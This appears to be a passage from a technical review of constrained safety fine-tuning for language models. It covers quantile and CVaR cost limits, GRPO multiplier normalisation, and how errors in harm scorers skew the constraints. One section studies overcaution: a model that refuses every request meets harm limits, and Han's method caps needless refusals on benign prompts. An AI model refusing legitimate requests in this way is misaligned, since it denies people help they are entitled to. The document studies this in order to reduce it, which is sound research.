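Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's. They sort each model's costs and compare them quantile by quantile. If Q(q) is the new model's cost at quantile q and Q_ref(q) the starting model's, their method, RAD, requires

∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q(q)) dq ≥ κ.

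The weights w(q) can be equal, or they can be larger for the most harmful replies. Putting all the weight on the worst fraction of replies gives a version of the CVaR limit.

With equal weights, this condition can be looser than a limit on the average, because it ignores quantiles where the new model is worse. Suppose every reply from the starting model costs 0 and κ is 10. A new model with a cost of −12 on 90 per cent of replies and 50 on the rest scores 10.8 and passes, although its average cost is only 5.8 lower than the starting model's. It would fail if all the weight were on the worst tenth. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee on risk requires the new model to be no worse at any quantile.

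The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model, with three runs per method. The cost model rated 93 per cent of replies safe under Safe RLHF, 92 per cent under RAD with equal weights and 97 per cent under RAD with CVaR weights. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version was less helpful and had a higher average cost, but it had a lower cost in the tail, which its weights are designed to reduce. A version whose weights rise exponentially towards the worst replies reached 96 per cent with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF.

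The advantage was smaller when GPT-4o-mini judged replies to a separate set of adversarial prompts. It rated the CVaR version's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29 per cent of cases and more harmful in 25 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs. The exponential version did better, with its reply rated less harmful in 28 per cent of cases and more harmful in 20 per cent.

A tail measure can also replace the average reward. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to the reward together with the KL term and tests it on tasks involving sentiment and toxic text. Such training improves the average of the worst replies, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, but it sets no limit on harm.

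### Needless refusals

A model that refuses every request meets any reasonable harm limit. The helpfulness score discourages this, but it doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the model refuses. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, therefore sets two limits for a model that reads text and images. The average probability of harmful help on harmful prompts and the average probability of refusal on benign prompts must each be at most 10 per cent. Probabilities can't be negative, so an especially cautious reply can't count as less than zero.

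Han trains the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that needs no value network. GRPO samples several replies to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This division can cancel the effect of the multiplier λ. For example, if two replies to a harmful prompt have harm probabilities p of 0.2 and 0.8, and the reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.2 at λ = 0, and 0.2 and −2.2 at λ = 3. Both pairs standardise to +1 and −1. In Han's tests with this form of GRPO, λ rose above 3 but harm did not fall. The fix is to standardise reward and cost separately before multiplying the cost by λ.

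With this change and a correction to the harm and refusal scores, harmful replies to 1,037 new adversarial prompts fell from 8.9 per cent under ordinary GRPO to 4.8 per cent. Needless refusals rose from 1.3 to 4.0 per cent on 100 new benign prompts, or by about three replies. On a larger set of 400 benign prompts, Han reports at most 2 per cent. The increase in refusals was therefore small, at least for this 2-billion-parameter model. However, the limits apply to the training prompts, and new prompts can be harder. In a test of different harm limits, a limit of 5 per cent led to a harm rate of 6.5 per cent on new prompts.

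A designer can also maximise safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) does this in an experiment with two candidate replies per prompt. The trained policy scored −0.629 for helpfulness on test prompts, above the required −0.647. The starting policy had scored −0.887 on the training data, and the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60 with training. This constraint protects average helpfulness but doesn't limit how often the model refuses.

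### Errors in the harm score

A multiplier responds to the measured cost, which can differ from the true cost. If a scorer overstates a rate by b on average, the multiplier settles when the true rate plus b equals the limit d, so the true rate is d − b. Han's scorer gave an average refusal probability of 18 per cent on benign prompts where the labelled rate was 2 per cent. The true rate would have had to be −6 per cent to meet the limit of 10 per cent. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising and discouraged refusals that were already rare, and harm fell only to 7.6 per cent. An error in the other direction would be more dangerous, because if a scorer understates harm by 5 percentage points, a 10 per cent limit allows a true rate of 15 per cent.

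Han corrected the scores using labelled replies to training prompts. The labels came from the same AI judge that later measured harm, which could have made the result look better than it was. This overlap probably explains little of the improvement, because in a related set-up, a correction based on another judge's labels gave 6.6 per cent harm instead of 6.1.

Safe RLHF's scorers have errors too. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86 per cent of test replies as harmful or harmless, and identified the more harmful of two replies 70 per cent of the time. The 2.45 per cent figure for harmful replies is more trustworthy because it comes from human labels. In the RePO tests, the cost model rated 96 per cent of Alpaca's replies safe, while GPT-4 rated only 72 per cent safe. The two evaluations used different prompts, so errors in the cost model may not explain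 the whole gap. Both ranked RePO above Safe RLHF, but a cost limit depends on the scores themselves as well as their ranking.

A per-reply limit is more sensitive to some of these errors than a limit on the average. If a cost model gives a harmless medical answer a positive score, RePO penalises the answer, and a score that is too low on another answer can't offset the error. Because λ never falls, repeated false alarms also permanently increase the penalty. A designer who uses a per-reply limit to prevent rare harm should therefore check how often the cost model mistakes useful answers for harmful ones.
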